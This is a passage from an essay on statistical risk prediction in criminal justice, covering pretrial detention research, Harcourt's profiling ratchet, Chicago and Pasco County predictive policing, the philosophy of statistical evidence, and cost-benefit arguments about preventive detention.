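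They don't ask courts to stop using the tools until developers meet this standard. They point out that a judge's private hunch can also be self-fulfilling and is harder to examine. That's a fair reply to anyone who wants to go back to unaided judgement, but it gives developers little reason to meet the standard soon.

Selective labels also make the standard hard to meet. To forecast how Terrell would do on probation, a developer needs to know how people like him do on probation, but judges may have sent most of them to prison. Comparing strict and lenient judges gives only an average effect for borderline defendants, not two reliable forecasts for one person.

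### What detention does to borderline defendants

The best-known evidence on whether confinement causes later crime comes from Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*. They compared defendants who happened to get strict or lenient bail judges, using more than 400,000 cases from Philadelphia and Miami and linking them to tax records. Dobbie and Yang summarise the effects of detention on defendants about whom judges disagree:

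| Outcome | Effect of detention (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| New arrest before the case ended | −18.9 |
| Missed court date | −15.6 |
| New arrest after the case ended | +12.1 |
| Conviction | +14.0 |
| Formal employment three to four years after the bail hearing | −9.4 |

Detaining 100 such defendants would prevent about 19 from being arrested again while they waited for trial, but would lead to about 12 more being arrested later. Over the whole period, the study found no net effect on future crime. Detention also increased convictions, mostly through guilty pleas, probably because a detained person has a weaker bargaining position and can sometimes go home at once by pleading guilty. The researchers suspect that a conviction makes it harder to find work, and that being out of work leads to more crime.

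A judge who looked only at the later arrests might conclude that the forecast was right, even though detention caused some of them. A conviction can also raise the person's next score on tools that count earlier convictions, such as the Public Safety Assessment.

These results support the general idea behind Terrell's story, but they come from detention before trial, not years in prison. Only about 13% of the defendants were borderline, and they were much more likely than the others to face misdemeanour or nonviolent charges. Detaining people whom nearly every judge considers dangerous might prevent more crime than it causes. The study also measured the effects of detention regardless of the judge's reasons, so it can't show how often a risk score starts the process.

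### Harcourt's ratchet

Acting on a forecast can also distort the records of a whole group, as the law professor Bernard Harcourt described in *Against Prediction* (2007). Suppose a town has 2,000 people in group A, 8% of whom carry drugs, and 8,000 in group B, 6% of whom do. Group A has 160 carriers and group B has 480, so group A's true share of carriers is 25%.

The police search 1,000 people a year, chosen at random within each group. In the first year, they search the groups in proportion to their size. After that, they give group A the same share of searches as it had of the previous year's discoveries:

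| Year | Searches of group A | Carriers found in A | Carriers found in B | Group A's share of carriers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 16 | 48 | 25% |
| 2 | 250 | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 3 | 308 | 25 | 42 | 37% |
| 4 | 372 | 30 | 38 | 44% |
| 5 | 441 | 35 | 34 | 51% |

By the fifth year, just over half of the carriers the police find belong to group A, although group A still makes up 25% of all carriers. If both groups carried drugs at the same rate, group A's share of the carriers found wouldn't keep rising, but any initial imbalance in searches would persist.

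The police could avoid the error by dividing discoveries by searches, which gives 8% for group A every year. A risk tool usually can't make this correction for an individual, because a criminal record lists arrests but not searches that found nothing.

The example assumes that searches don't change how many people carry drugs, but they may deter some people. Moving searches from B to A then reduces crime only if it deters more people in A than it encourages in B. Suppose the change persuades 10 people in A to stop carrying drugs, but 20 people in B start because they feel safer. The police will find more drugs than before, but more people will be carrying them. Harcourt thought this was a real danger if people in the profiled group had fewer legal ways to earn money and so responded less to the threat of a search.

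Economists tend to accept the condition but question whether the ratchet continues. In a model that John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd published in 2001, police shift searches toward group A only while searches of that group are more likely to succeed. People in A respond by carrying drugs less often until the success rates in the two groups are equal, perhaps at 7%, and the police stop shifting their searches. A group with a high crime rate might also respond to policing more strongly than others, in which case searching it more would reduce crime.

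This reply works better for police who track success rates than for police who follow raw arrest counts. Even in the model, equal success rates don't guarantee the least crime. Whether profiling reduces crime depends on how strongly each group responds, which is hard to measure because most offenders are never caught.

Selective searching can also make a group look safer than it is. If officers search people in group A on weak suspicion and people in group B only on strong suspicion, they may find drugs less often on people in group A. A program trained on the results could then underestimate that group's risk. Rambachan and Roth (2020) study this kind of effect and illustrate it with data from New York's stop-and-frisk searches.

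### Police lists in Chicago and Pasco County

In March 2013, Chicago's police department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people. The statistical model used for the list estimated who was likely to become a homicide victim rather than who was likely to commit a homicide. It counted how often police had arrested a person together with someone who later became a homicide victim, and also counted arrests that linked the person to a victim through one other person. Police officials then adjusted the list.

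*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is the research organisation RAND's evaluation of the list. Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the list, and most districts simply told officers to contact the people on it. Nobody mentioned the list in about two-thirds of the 48 management presentations the researchers watched.

The researchers compared the listed people with others who had similar records and links to homicide victims. Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the researchers found similar drops when they tested false start dates, so the list probably wasn't the cause.

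People on the list were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects in unsolved cases. The extra arrests might have caught real shooters, or officers might have suspected people because they were on the list. The comparison wasn't randomised, so some unrecorded difference between the groups could also explain the extra arrests. These arrests don't prove that the list identified dangerous people, because they partly reflect how police used it.

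From 2013 to 2022, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, classified some people as "prolific offenders" and sent deputies to check on them at home. A separate part of the programme marked school pupils as "at risk" if they got one D in a semester, missed three or four days in a quarter, or were the victim of certain crimes, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students*.

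Robert Jones, whose son was on the list, told FOX 13 News that deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). They arrested his son 16 times and Jones six times, including once over uncut grass. The 2024 *Order* of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida notes that Jones was never convicted. It also lists other parents' complaints about citations for missing mailbox numbers and for keeping chickens.

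Deputies who visit a house often enough will probably find some violation, and may arrest someone for resisting them. Those incidents are weak evidence that the son was going to commit a burglary, but they can make the family look like lawbreakers. The accounts come from people who sued, so they can't show how deputies treated everyone on the list. They also don't show whether the visits prevented any crime.

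Jones and three others sued the sheriff in 2021. In August 2024, the court found that the written policies weren't unconstitutional on their face, but left for trial the question of whether deputies had violated the plaintiffs' rights in practice. The two sides settled that December for $105,000. According to the agreement, which the Institute for Justice (2024) published, the checks went beyond the ordinary freedom to knock on someone's door and interfered with family life and personal liberty. The sheriff promised not to bring back a similar programme.

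Wilson (2024) reports in *Case Closed* that the plaintiffs' lawyers called this an admission that the programme had violated the Constitution. But the sheriff also "denies liability" in the agreement, which is worded as a compromise, so no court ever decided the question. Since January 2023, the sheriff's office has had a new programme for "focused offenders". It has no scoring system and no random checks, but deputies can still visit the people they select.

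## Why may statistics detain a person but not convict one?

Deputies could visit a family's home because the son was on the Pasco list, but no prosecutor could have used the list to convict him of a burglary. Similarly, a judge may detain a defendant partly because of a violence label that is right about 12% of the time, but at a trial even statistical evidence that is right 99% of the time may not be enough to convict.

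*Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao 2023) describes a standard example. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard. Ninety-nine of them join a planned attack on a guard and one refuses, but there is no evidence of who refused. Suppose prosecutors pick one prisoner, Miller, at random and charge him with the attack. There is a 99% chance that he is guilty, but most people wouldn't convict him.

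*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a similar case. 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets, so the chance that John, one of the spectators, is a gatecrasher is also 99%. It seems wrong to convict him on that figure, but fine to convict him on a video that is no more reliable.

Preferring individualised evidence to statistical evidence can lead to more mistakes. Individualised evidence is connected to the particular act or person, such as testimony from a witness who saw Miller hit the guard. If a court convicted all 100 prisoners, it would punish one innocent person, whereas if it convicted 100 people on individualised evidence that is right 95% of the time, it would punish five. Yet *Sense and "Sensitivity"* (Enoch and Fisher, 2015) notes that courts often exclude statistical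 evidence even when it makes guilt just as probable as individualised evidence does.

### How sure a court has to be

American courts mainly use three standards of proof, and judges have put rough numbers on them in surveys. For the two lower standards, Pollanen gives McCauliff's 1982 results from a survey of federal judges. For the highest, *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986) gives results from a 1969 survey by Rita James Simon.

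| Standard | Typical use | Probability, according to judges |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | About 55% on average |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Federal detention of dangerous defendants before trial | About 75% on average |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 100% for nearly a third of judges, 95% or less for over two-thirds |

Miller's 99% is more than most of the judges in Simon's survey required for a conviction. The judges who answered 100% can't have applied that standard literally, because no witness is infallible. So if 99% isn't enough to convict Miller, the reason can't be that the number is too low.

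### What a bare rate leaves out

Thomson's explanation is that individualised evidence has a causal connection to the crime. In her main example, a taxi weaves across the road at night and forces Mrs Smith to crash. She couldn't see its colour, but Red Cab operates six out of ten taxis in town. Thomson describes three kinds of further evidence that would be individualised:

- A witness says the taxi looked red. The taxi's colour would explain what the witness saw.
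- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, and it turned into a drunken brawl. The party would explain the accident.
- A red taxi hit a parked car four blocks away soon afterwards, and its driver seemed drunk. The driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Red Cab's 60% share of the taxis has no such connection to the accident. Thomson argues that if Red Cab was responsible, jurors who relied only on that share would be right just by luck. She doesn't claim that individualised evidence is always more reliable.

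She compares jurors to Alfred, who knows that Bert has five of the 100 tickets in a lottery and can reasonably be 95% sure that Bert will lose. But if Alfred tells Bert "I know you are going to lose" and persuades him to throw away his tickets, Bert can complain even if he does lose, because Alfred had no inside information. Jurors who find someone guilty also give their word that something is true, and they know that punishment will follow.

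Chiao objects that the statistics in the prison yard do have a causal connection to Miller. If he had refused to join in and everyone else had acted the same, 98 prisoners would be guilty instead of 99. But the count depends on what each of the 100 prisoners did. Thomson requires the evidence to involve something that distinguishes the suspect from the alternatives, and the count doesn't distinguish Miller from the man who refused.

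Enoch and colleagues use a different test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if someone who holds it would probably not have held it had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, about 99% of the crowd would still be gatecrashers, and a court relying on that figure would still convict him. But in that case there would probably be no video of him climbing the fence.

Sensitivity may explain why we don't say that a court knows John is guilty, but Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask which legal system you would choose for your children, one that convicts only when the court knows the defendant is guilty or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the more accurate system, and they call the other choice a kind of fetishism.

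They distrust statistics for a practical reason. If John knows that the court will convict everyone in the stadium, buying a ticket won't protect him, so he might as well sneak in. Chiao replies that this effect on behavior may often be small, because few people know what evidence courts accept, and most have moral reasons not to attack a guard, whatever the courts do. That seems right for assault, though less so for sneaking into a stadium.

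The philosopher Martin Smith's test, which Enoch and colleagues also discuss, is whether misleading evidence would need an explanation. If a witness says she saw Miller hit the guard and he didn't, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps the light was bad, or she lied. If Miller is the one prisoner who refused, no such explanation is needed, because the 99% figure already implies that one prisoner didn't take part.

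It's less clear why this should matter to Miller. Chiao argues that a wrongful conviction is wrong because the defendant is innocent, and that Miller would be no better off if a mistaken witness had put him in prison. This is a good objection if the only aim is to avoid punishing innocent people. But when a mistake would need explaining, the defendant also has something to investigate. Miller's lawyer can ask the witness how far away she was standing, but can't question the 99% in that way.

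### Are witnesses statistical too?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that there are two kinds of evidence. As Chiao presents the argument, a witness is useful only because people are generally good at recognising others, remembering what they saw and reporting it accurately. If similar witnesses are right 70% of the time, a court that relies on her testimony is relying on a rate, just as it would be if it relied on a company's 70% share of the buses in town.

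Forensic evidence works in much the same way. A DNA match is persuasive because few people have the same profile. Chiao points out that courts can convict people whom police found only by searching a DNA database, although the case against them depends on how unlikely a chance match would be.

Thomson could accept nearly all of this. She grants that our confidence in any causal explanation may ultimately rest on statistics. If a witness often mistakes other colours for red, we should be less sure that a red taxi caused her to see red. But those statistics concern how well her testimony tracks the colour of this taxi, whereas Red Cab's market share would be 60% whichever taxi caused the crash. DNA evidence also fits this account because, as Enoch and colleagues note, police probably wouldn't have found the defendant's DNA at the scene if he hadn't committed the crime.

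Schauer's argument therefore rules out a popular version of the distinction, that statistics are about groups and human judgement is about individuals, but not the distinction itself. Chiao gives the example of a judge who decides bail without an algorithm, by considering things like a defendant's drug use and lack of steady work. Like a clinician's opinion, this decision rests on generalisations about other people, and the judge may never have checked whether they are true.

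Chiao also argues that whether a rate distinguishes the guilty from the innocent depends on who was initially under suspicion. Suppose 9,900 people live near the prison and any of them might have joined the attack. A rule of convicting everyone who was in the yard would correctly clear all 9,900 and wrongly convict one person. A rate can be very informative in that case, but it doesn't help decide whether Miller is guilty, because everyone already knows that the attackers came from the yard.

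### Evidence of a crime that hasn't happened

A future crime can't leave a fingerprint or a witness, since an effect can't come before its cause. But individualised evidence of a future event is possible on Thomson's account, because the drunken party in her example came before the accident. If a man intends to attack his former partner, that intention could cause him to buy a knife today and use it next week.

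Applying the three tests to the 21-year-old defendant charged with assault gives roughly these results:

| Evidence | Causal connection to a future crime? | Would it probably be different if he weren't going to offend? | Would it need explaining if he didn't offend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is 21 | Perhaps | No | No |
| He has earlier arrests | Perhaps | Not much | No |
| He threatened someone | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
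| He has a detailed plan and a weapon | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Age and earlier arrests are the weakest evidence, even though both may be connected to the causes of crime. Young people may offend more because they are more impulsive, and someone's arrests may reflect a violent temper that will cause the next offence, though they may also reflect where the police patrol. Either way, many people with the same age and record will never be violent, and these facts don't distinguish them from the people who will, just as the count in the yard doesn't identify the man who refused.

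His age and record are also already settled, so they are the same whether or not he commits a crime after his release. A record does slightly better than age on the sensitivity test, because a person less inclined to crime might have been arrested fewer times.

Some people make threats in anger without intending to act, while a threat that names a time and place may be part of a plan. Preparation is better evidence than a threat because it takes effort, and someone who did not plan an attack would rarely write out another person's daily movements and buy a gun.

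But even a detailed plan is only evidence of what someone intended when he made it. He may lose his nerve, make up with his former partner or listen to a friend. Even the best evidence of a future crime therefore leaves open whether he will choose to commit it. Evidence of a past crime doesn't have this limit, because the offender has already made that choice.

Where the evidence of a future crime is strongest, the person has often already committed a crime, such as an illegal threat, a conspiracy or an attempt. Thomson imagines two men, Tice and Simonson, who separately shoot at the same enemy, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. A single pellet kills the enemy. She doesn't think the 95% chance that it was Tice's justifies convicting him of murder, but there is ordinary evidence that both men attempted it. Similarly, the state can prosecute a would-be attacker for what he has already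 done to prepare, without proving what he would have done next.

The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal record, which are the weaker kinds of evidence on all three tests. Barbara Underwood's *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979) raises a related worry that predicting what people will do can seem to treat them as objects rather than as people who make choices, especially when the prediction relies on facts they can't control. A defendant can't change his age. He may once have been able to avoid his convictions, but he can't remove them now. He can still decide whether to make threats or buy a weapon.

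The practical argument about incentives has less force against detention than against conviction. Detention prevents someone from committing an assault on the street whether or not they have any reason to behave. Using criminal records to decide whom to detain could even discourage people from getting a record, although it would do less to deter those who already have one. Enoch and colleagues accept that where the incentives don't matter, courts have no practical reason to refuse accurate statistics. On their view, the case against using a risk score at a bail hearing depends mostly on how accurate the score is.

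### Proving a risk, and proving that it is high

A simpler explanation for the difference in treatment is that trials and bail hearings settle different questions. Chiao borrows a distinction from the philosopher Susan Haack between "probably, S did X" and "S will probably do X". Miller either attacked the guard or didn't, and the 99% measures our uncertainty about which. At a bail hearing, the probability is part of what the prosecution has to prove. It must show an elevated risk that the defendant will commit a crime or flee, not that he will do so. A group's rate is good evidence of that risk, even if it's poor evidence that a particular member of the group did something.

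It is easy to confuse how sure the court is with how high the risk is. Under the US Bail Reform Act, a federal judge can detain a defendant as dangerous only if no conditions of release "will reasonably assure" other people's safety. The prosecution must support this with clear and convincing evidence, which federal judges put at about 75% certainty. The 75% is how sure the judge must be that no conditions would be enough, not how likely the defendant must be to commit a crime.

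Suppose a witness says that the defendant threatened to shoot a neighbour. Assume, with invented numbers, that his risk of violence is 40% if he made the threat and 4% if he didn't. A judge who is 75% sure that he made it could regard the threat as proved. The defendant's overall risk would then be:

(0.75 × 40%) + (0.25 × 4%) = 31%

The 75% is how sure the judge is about the threat, and the 31% is the chance of violence. Whether 31% is too high depends on what "reasonably assure" means, and the Act gives no number for that.

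With a risk score, a judge can be almost certain about a risk that is itself fairly low. In the imaginary court that released 10,000 defendants, 12% of those labeled high-risk were later arrested for violence. With enough reliable records, a judge could be almost certain that this was the group's rate, and equally certain that 3% of all the defendants would be arrested for violence. If proving some risk to a high standard were enough, the court could detain all 10,000.

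Pollanen compares the accuracy of violence labels, 8% to 17%, with the 75% associated with clear and convincing evidence, but says this is only an analogy. The legal standard doesn't require a 75% chance of violence, so a label that is right 12% of the time doesn't automatically fail it. Solid statistics aren't enough to meet the standard either. Someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and a higher standard of proof can't settle that.

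### What the presumption of innocence covers

In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the US Supreme Court rejected the view that detaining people before trial necessarily violates the presumption of innocence. It reasoned that the presumption is a rule about who has to prove what at a criminal trial. Jurors must judge the defendant only on the evidence, and not assume guilt from the arrest or the charge. On this reading, the presumption doesn't restrict predictions.

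A wider reading is that officials may not treat anyone as guilty of a charge until a court convicts them. A judge could then detain a defendant as dangerous, but not by reasoning that he probably committed the assault and will therefore commit another. This would be a problem for the Public Safety Assessment, because three of the four points behind the 21-year-old's violence flag came from charges that no court had decided. A defender of the tool could say that adding these points doesn't treat him as guilty, because they only reflect how often people with such charges are arrested later. But a charge presumably predicts violence partly because many of the people charged are guilty, and an innocent defendant would get the same three points.

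On the widest reading of the presumption of innocence, the state must also presume that people will obey the law in future. That would rule out detaining anyone because of a risk score, but it might also stop a court from acting on a detailed plan for murder. Supporters of this reading could let strong evidence of a plan overcome the presumption, but they would need to say how strong. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt would be nearly impossible, because the person can still change his mind.

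Justice Thurgood Marshall argued against the narrow reading in his dissent in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). If a jury acquits a defendant, the state has to release him, even if it still considers him dangerous. But he was just as innocent in law the day before the trial. The acquittal doesn't change his age or earlier convictions either, so the part of his score that depends on them stays the same. If that score can't justify holding him after the acquittal, it's hard to see how it could have justified holding him before.

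The best answer is that a charge backed by evidence gives the state a temporary power over a defendant, which an acquittal ends. This is reasonable, since the state needs some power to make sure trials take place. But then the score alone never justified the detention. The answer also doesn't explain why a power meant for holding trials should extend to preventing unrelated crimes.

### Blame and danger

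The difference in treatment is partly a matter of principle. A jury that convicted Miller would declare that he attacked the guard and deserves punishment, though it would have no more reason to say this about him than about the man who refused. Enoch and colleagues tentatively suggest that blame may require knowledge. A judge who detains the 21-year-old only has to find that he poses a certain level of risk, and statistics can support that finding. The judge doesn't have to blame him for a future assault, or even believe that he will commit one.

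This explains why a rate can be relevant at a bail hearing and inadequate at a trial, but not why a court that frees Miller at 99% should detain someone else at 12%. A harmless person who is locked up loses the same time at home in either case. Anyone who objects to convicting Miller because he might be the one innocent man in 100 should be far more troubled by detaining people on a label that is wrong about nearly nine in ten of them.

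Courts can defend the distinction only if, in practice, they treat detention as something other than punishment. They would have to hold people no longer and no more harshly than safety requires, and avoid treating them as guilty. They would also need to argue that a 12% risk is high enough to justify locking someone up.

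## What could justify restricting a person for a crime not yet committed?

When a judge jails a defendant because of a 12% chance of violence, the obvious objection is that people deserve punishment only for what they have done, and this defendant hasn't committed the violence the judge fears. American courts answer that detention before trial isn't punishment, relying mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Salerno* (1987).

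### Detention as regulation

The case tested the part of the Bail Reform Act of 1984 that lets federal judges detain defendants they find dangerous. Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and Vincent Cafaro as one of its captains. They offered wiretapped conversations and two witnesses who would testify that Salerno had taken part in two murder conspiracies. Cafaro replied that the recordings were just "tough talk". A judge detained both men, an appeals court struck down that part of the law, and the Supreme Court restored it, six to three.

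To separate punishment from regulation, the Court first asked whether Congress had meant to punish. If not, it asked whether the detention had some other purpose and whether it was excessive for that purpose. The Court considered Congress's aim of preventing crimes by people on release legitimate. It found that detention was not excessive, because the law covered only serious charges, gave defendants a prompt hearing, limited the wait for trial and kept them apart from convicted prisoners where practicable. It added that the government already detains some people without convicting them, such as enemy aliens in wartime and mentally ill people who are dangerous.

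The decision is narrower than it sounds. Salerno and Cafaro had argued that the law was invalid in every case, so the Court only had to find that some detentions under it would be lawful. It didn't decide how likely a crime has to be, or when a long detention becomes punishment. The evidence against Salerno concerned what he and his associates were doing, rather than how often men with his record get arrested. The Court wrote of an "identified and articulable threat", and it isn't obvious that a score based on age and past convictions identifies such a threat.

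Justice Marshall's dissent, which also made the argument about acquitted defendants, attacked the majority's view that detention for safety is regulation. Suppose Congress finds that unemployed people commit a lot of violent crime, much of it at night, and orders every unemployed person to stay indoors from dusk to dawn. Marshall argued that the majority would have to call this curfew regulation too, since its aim would be safety. The majority could reply that the curfew would be excessive because it would confine so many harmless people, but the Court gave no way to measure how much confinement is excessive. Marshall also noted that the government agreed to release Cafaro once he became an informant, though it had argued that he was too dangerous to release.

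The legal scholar Paul Robinson argues in *Punishing Dangerousness* (2001) that the state often confines people to prevent crime but calls it punishment, for example by giving repeat offenders very long sentences. This is nearly the opposite of Marshall's complaint that the state was punishing people and calling it prevention. A judge fixes such a sentence at the start, so nobody has to check ten years later whether the prisoner is still dangerous. Robinson would rather have courts punish people for what they did and then, if necessary, openly detain those who are dangerous under separate rules. That would be more honest, but an open system could easily grow, since officials get the blame when someone they release commits a crime.

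### Weighing the crime against the confinement

The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson offer a way to decide what is excessive. The Supreme Court allows detention when the interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), take this to mean that detention must at least prevent more harm than it causes. In symbols, a court may restrict someone only if:

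p × e × H > L

Here p is the chance that the person will commit the crime, e is the share of such crimes that the restriction prevents, H is the harm of the crime, and L is the harm the restriction does to the person.

If 3% of defendants would be arrested for violence, a label with a likelihood ratio of 4 is right about 11% of the time. If detention prevents all of the predicted crimes (e = 1), then 0.11 times the harm of the crime (H) must be greater than the harm of one detention (L). H must therefore be more than about nine times L, because the court would detain about nine people for each crime it prevented.

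| Chance of the crime (p) | Share prevented (e) | The crime must be worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2 detentions |
| 11% | 100% | 9 detentions |
| 11% | 50% | 18 detentions |
| 2.5% | 100% | 40 detentions |

The value of e depends on how long we keep counting crimes. In the Philadelphia and Miami study, detaining borderline defendants prevented arrests before trial but led to later ones, with no net effect on crime. If e is close to zero, hardly any crime is serious enough for detention to pass the test.

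Detention also has to be better than milder restrictions, not just release. Suppose an ankle monitor would prevent half of the crimes that detention would, with a tenth of the harm to the defendant. Detention would prevent the other half too, but would add harm of 0.9 × L. With p at 11%, the crime would have to be about 16 times as bad as the detention to justify jail over the monitor.

It's hard to compare the harm of a crime with the harm of detention. Researchers often value harms by asking how much people would pay to avoid them, but a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to imagine being both the detainee and the victim, and to say, for example, whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days were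 as bad as a robbery, and a month was as bad as an aggravated assault.

The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* adds that nearly a third of the respondents had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had. A similar share had experienced crime, as victims or through a loved one. The median answers in both groups were almost the same as in the full sample, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the results.

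If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, then jailing someone for a month prevents as much harm as it causes only if that person is certain to commit one. A shorter detention could be justified by a lower risk. Stevenson and Mayson think it might be justified to jail people for two weeks if they had a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time, because two such detentions would add up to a month in jail and prevent one assault on average. But no existing tool can identify people with a risk that high. In the highest-risk group on COMPAS, only 2.5% of people were arrested for a new violent offence within a month, so a court would have to hold 40 of them for a month to prevent one violent offence. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that the danger of a new crime almost never justifies detention before trial if courts count a defendant's suffering as much as a victim's.

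*Choosing Freedom*, an Inquest article they wrote with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, acknowledges that people may be bad at imagining jail or an assault. The survey also leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a neighbourhood's fear of crime or a child's loss of a jailed parent. And these median answers are for burglary, robbery and assault, not rape or murder. If a murder were 100 times as bad as a serious assault, a 1% chance that someone would commit murder within the month would justify jailing them for that month. But hardly anyone is that likely to commit murder, and a court would need some way to find the few who are.

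A deeper disagreement is whether L should count in full. Many people feel that a court should give a man's liberty less weight than his partner's safety if he has probably beaten her. Stevenson and Mayson find this the hardest objection to dismiss. But discounting his suffering because he is probably guilty is hard to distinguish from punishing him before trial, and the Supreme Court upheld detention only because it found that detention isn't punishment.

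### The parity argument

The cost-benefit test doesn't depend on whether the person faces charges. Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), asks why a charge should matter. If a state ran a risk tool on everyone who visited a driving licence office, and jailed those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months, most people would be appalled. Yet 16% is the rearrest rate for the high-risk group on a pretrial tool in Florida. Mayson argues that if that risk isn't enough to jail someone who came to renew a licence, it isn't enough to jail a defendant either. Mayson calls this the parity principle.

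A criminal charge can still be evidence of risk. An arrest for assault might raise someone's estimated risk from 5% to 16%, and Mayson would let a court use the higher figure. In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) is stricter and would bar judges from deciding facts about the case before trial. But Mayson's argument compares two people who both have a 16% risk once the court has accounted for the charge. Justice Stevens argued similarly in his *Salerno* dissent that if Salerno was too dangerous to be free after his indictment, he was presumably just as dangerous the day before.

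The parity principle doesn't rule out preventive detention, because a state could satisfy it by also detaining dangerous people who face no charges. That isn't absurd, since health officials may quarantine a nurse who has worked with Ebola patients, even though the nurse has done nothing wrong. But quarantine applies to anyone who might carry the disease, so it gives no reason to single out defendants. It also differs from preventive detention because a virus can spread whatever the nurse decides to do, whereas an assault happens only if someone chooses to commit it.

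Anyone who wants a lower threshold for defendants has to justify it by a difference other than risk. The philosopher Alec Walen argues that people normally have an immunity to long-term preventive detention, and that the punishment for a crime can include losing it for a time. This could help justify holding a dangerous prisoner after an ordinary sentence ends, and Mayson doesn't dispute that a conviction might make such a difference. But a defendant awaiting trial has not been convicted of the charged crime, and fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction.

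Walen also argues that the state may detain some defendants briefly because it may ask people to make fairly small sacrifices for the general welfare. But a month in jail isn't a small sacrifice if it is as bad as a serious assault. The argument would also allow the state to ask the same sacrifice of people who face no charges.

People awaiting trial have special duties to come to court and leave the witnesses alone, and a court can restrict them to make sure they do. Mayson accepts this, but those duties don't justify restricting someone to prevent an assault unrelated to the trial. The philosopher Antony Duff has suggested a broader duty to reassure other people when your conduct gives them reason to distrust you. One could argue that a person charged with violence owes the public this reassurance, but Duff doesn't think the duty justifies detention to prevent unrelated crimes. The duty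 also depends on whether the defendant did what the charge alleges, which the trial hasn't settled yet.

Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan argue that the state is responsible for the crimes of a dangerous defendant it releases, because it already had the defendant in custody. Mayson replies that this assumes the state had a right to keep the defendant. If a nurse is released from quarantine and commits a domestic assault a week later, nobody would blame the health officials, because they had no right to hold the nurse any longer.

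Mayson takes the practical differences more seriously. An arrest brings a dangerous person to the state's attention, and detention before trial has to end when the case does. Both could make detaining defendants less burdensome than a wider system that might keep expanding. Mayson doubts that the difference is clear enough to justify a separate standard, but admits that this is speculative because no comparable system exists for people who have not been charged.

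### Punishing a crime that is certain to happen

Some critics think no level of risk can justify restricting a person for a crime not yet committed. Duff describes a traditional liberal principle that the state should leave responsible people free to decide what to do, and coerce them only once they "embark on a criminal enterprise". On this view, the state must presume that a responsible person can refrain from crime, even if many people with the same risk score go on to offend. Detaining someone because of a forecast treats them as if they had already made a choice that is still open to them.

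This principle would still let the police stop someone who has bought a gun and written out a victim's daily movements. In *Beyond “Fairness”* (2025), Sabera would similarly allow detention in rare cases based on highly suspicious actions, but not on a prediction. Sabera expects such detention to be seldom needed, because the preparation is often itself a crime.

Critics of preventive detention usually cite its mistakes along with their other objections, so imagining a forecast that can't be mistaken helps to test the other objections separately. In 1992 the philosopher Christopher New described a driver who is certain to break the speed limit. The police can't stop him and won't be able to reach him afterwards, but they can fine him beforehand. New saw nothing wrong with this in principle. If the police know beyond a reasonable doubt that the driver will deserve the fine, he argued, it shouldn't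 matter whether they fine him before or after he speeds. On this view, courts wait until after a crime to punish only because they usually can't be sure who will commit it.

Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that the driver is still innocent when he gets the fine, and that respecting him as a person means leaving him the chance to change his mind. A defender of New could say that if he really might change his mind, the police don't know that he will speed, so the example has changed. But a person can be certain to do something and still be able not to do it. We can be certain that a loving mother won't sell her baby for $10, even though nothing prevents her.

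On New's view, a perfect forecast would remove the objection to punishing people in advance, but on Smilansky's it wouldn't. Neither view supports punishing anyone on the basis of a real risk score, since New's argument requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt and most high-risk labels for violence are wrong.

New's argument also doesn't carry over to detention. His driver pays the fine and then speeds, so he comes to deserve it. Someone whose detention prevents a crime never comes to deserve punishment for it. The justification for detention must therefore be protecting other people, which may be enough when the danger is extreme. Justice Stevens voted to strike down the law in *Salerno*, but found it hard to accept that the government couldn't detain someone who was virtually certain to kill a group of innocent people in the immediate future. Sabera discusses a harder case, killing the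 young Hitler before he has done anything, and concludes that even a possible harm that grave can't by itself justify incapacitating someone.

### Risk in sentencing

A convicted offender already deserves some punishment, so a judge who considers risk is not confining someone for the forecast alone. Under an approach that the legal scholar Norval Morris called limiting retributivism, what the offender deserves sets the limits of the sentence, and the judge can consider other aims within them. If a burglary deserves two to four years, a low-risk burglar might get two and a high-risk burglar four, but no risk score could justify five.

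Sabera also treats desert as a limit but rejects any use of statistical predictions to justify punishment. One reason is that more serious crimes should get harsher sentences. If robbery deserves three to six years, a low-risk robber could get three years while a high-risk burglar gets four for a less serious crime. A supporter of Morris's approach could answer that the burglar has no grounds for complaint, because he gets no more than he deserves.

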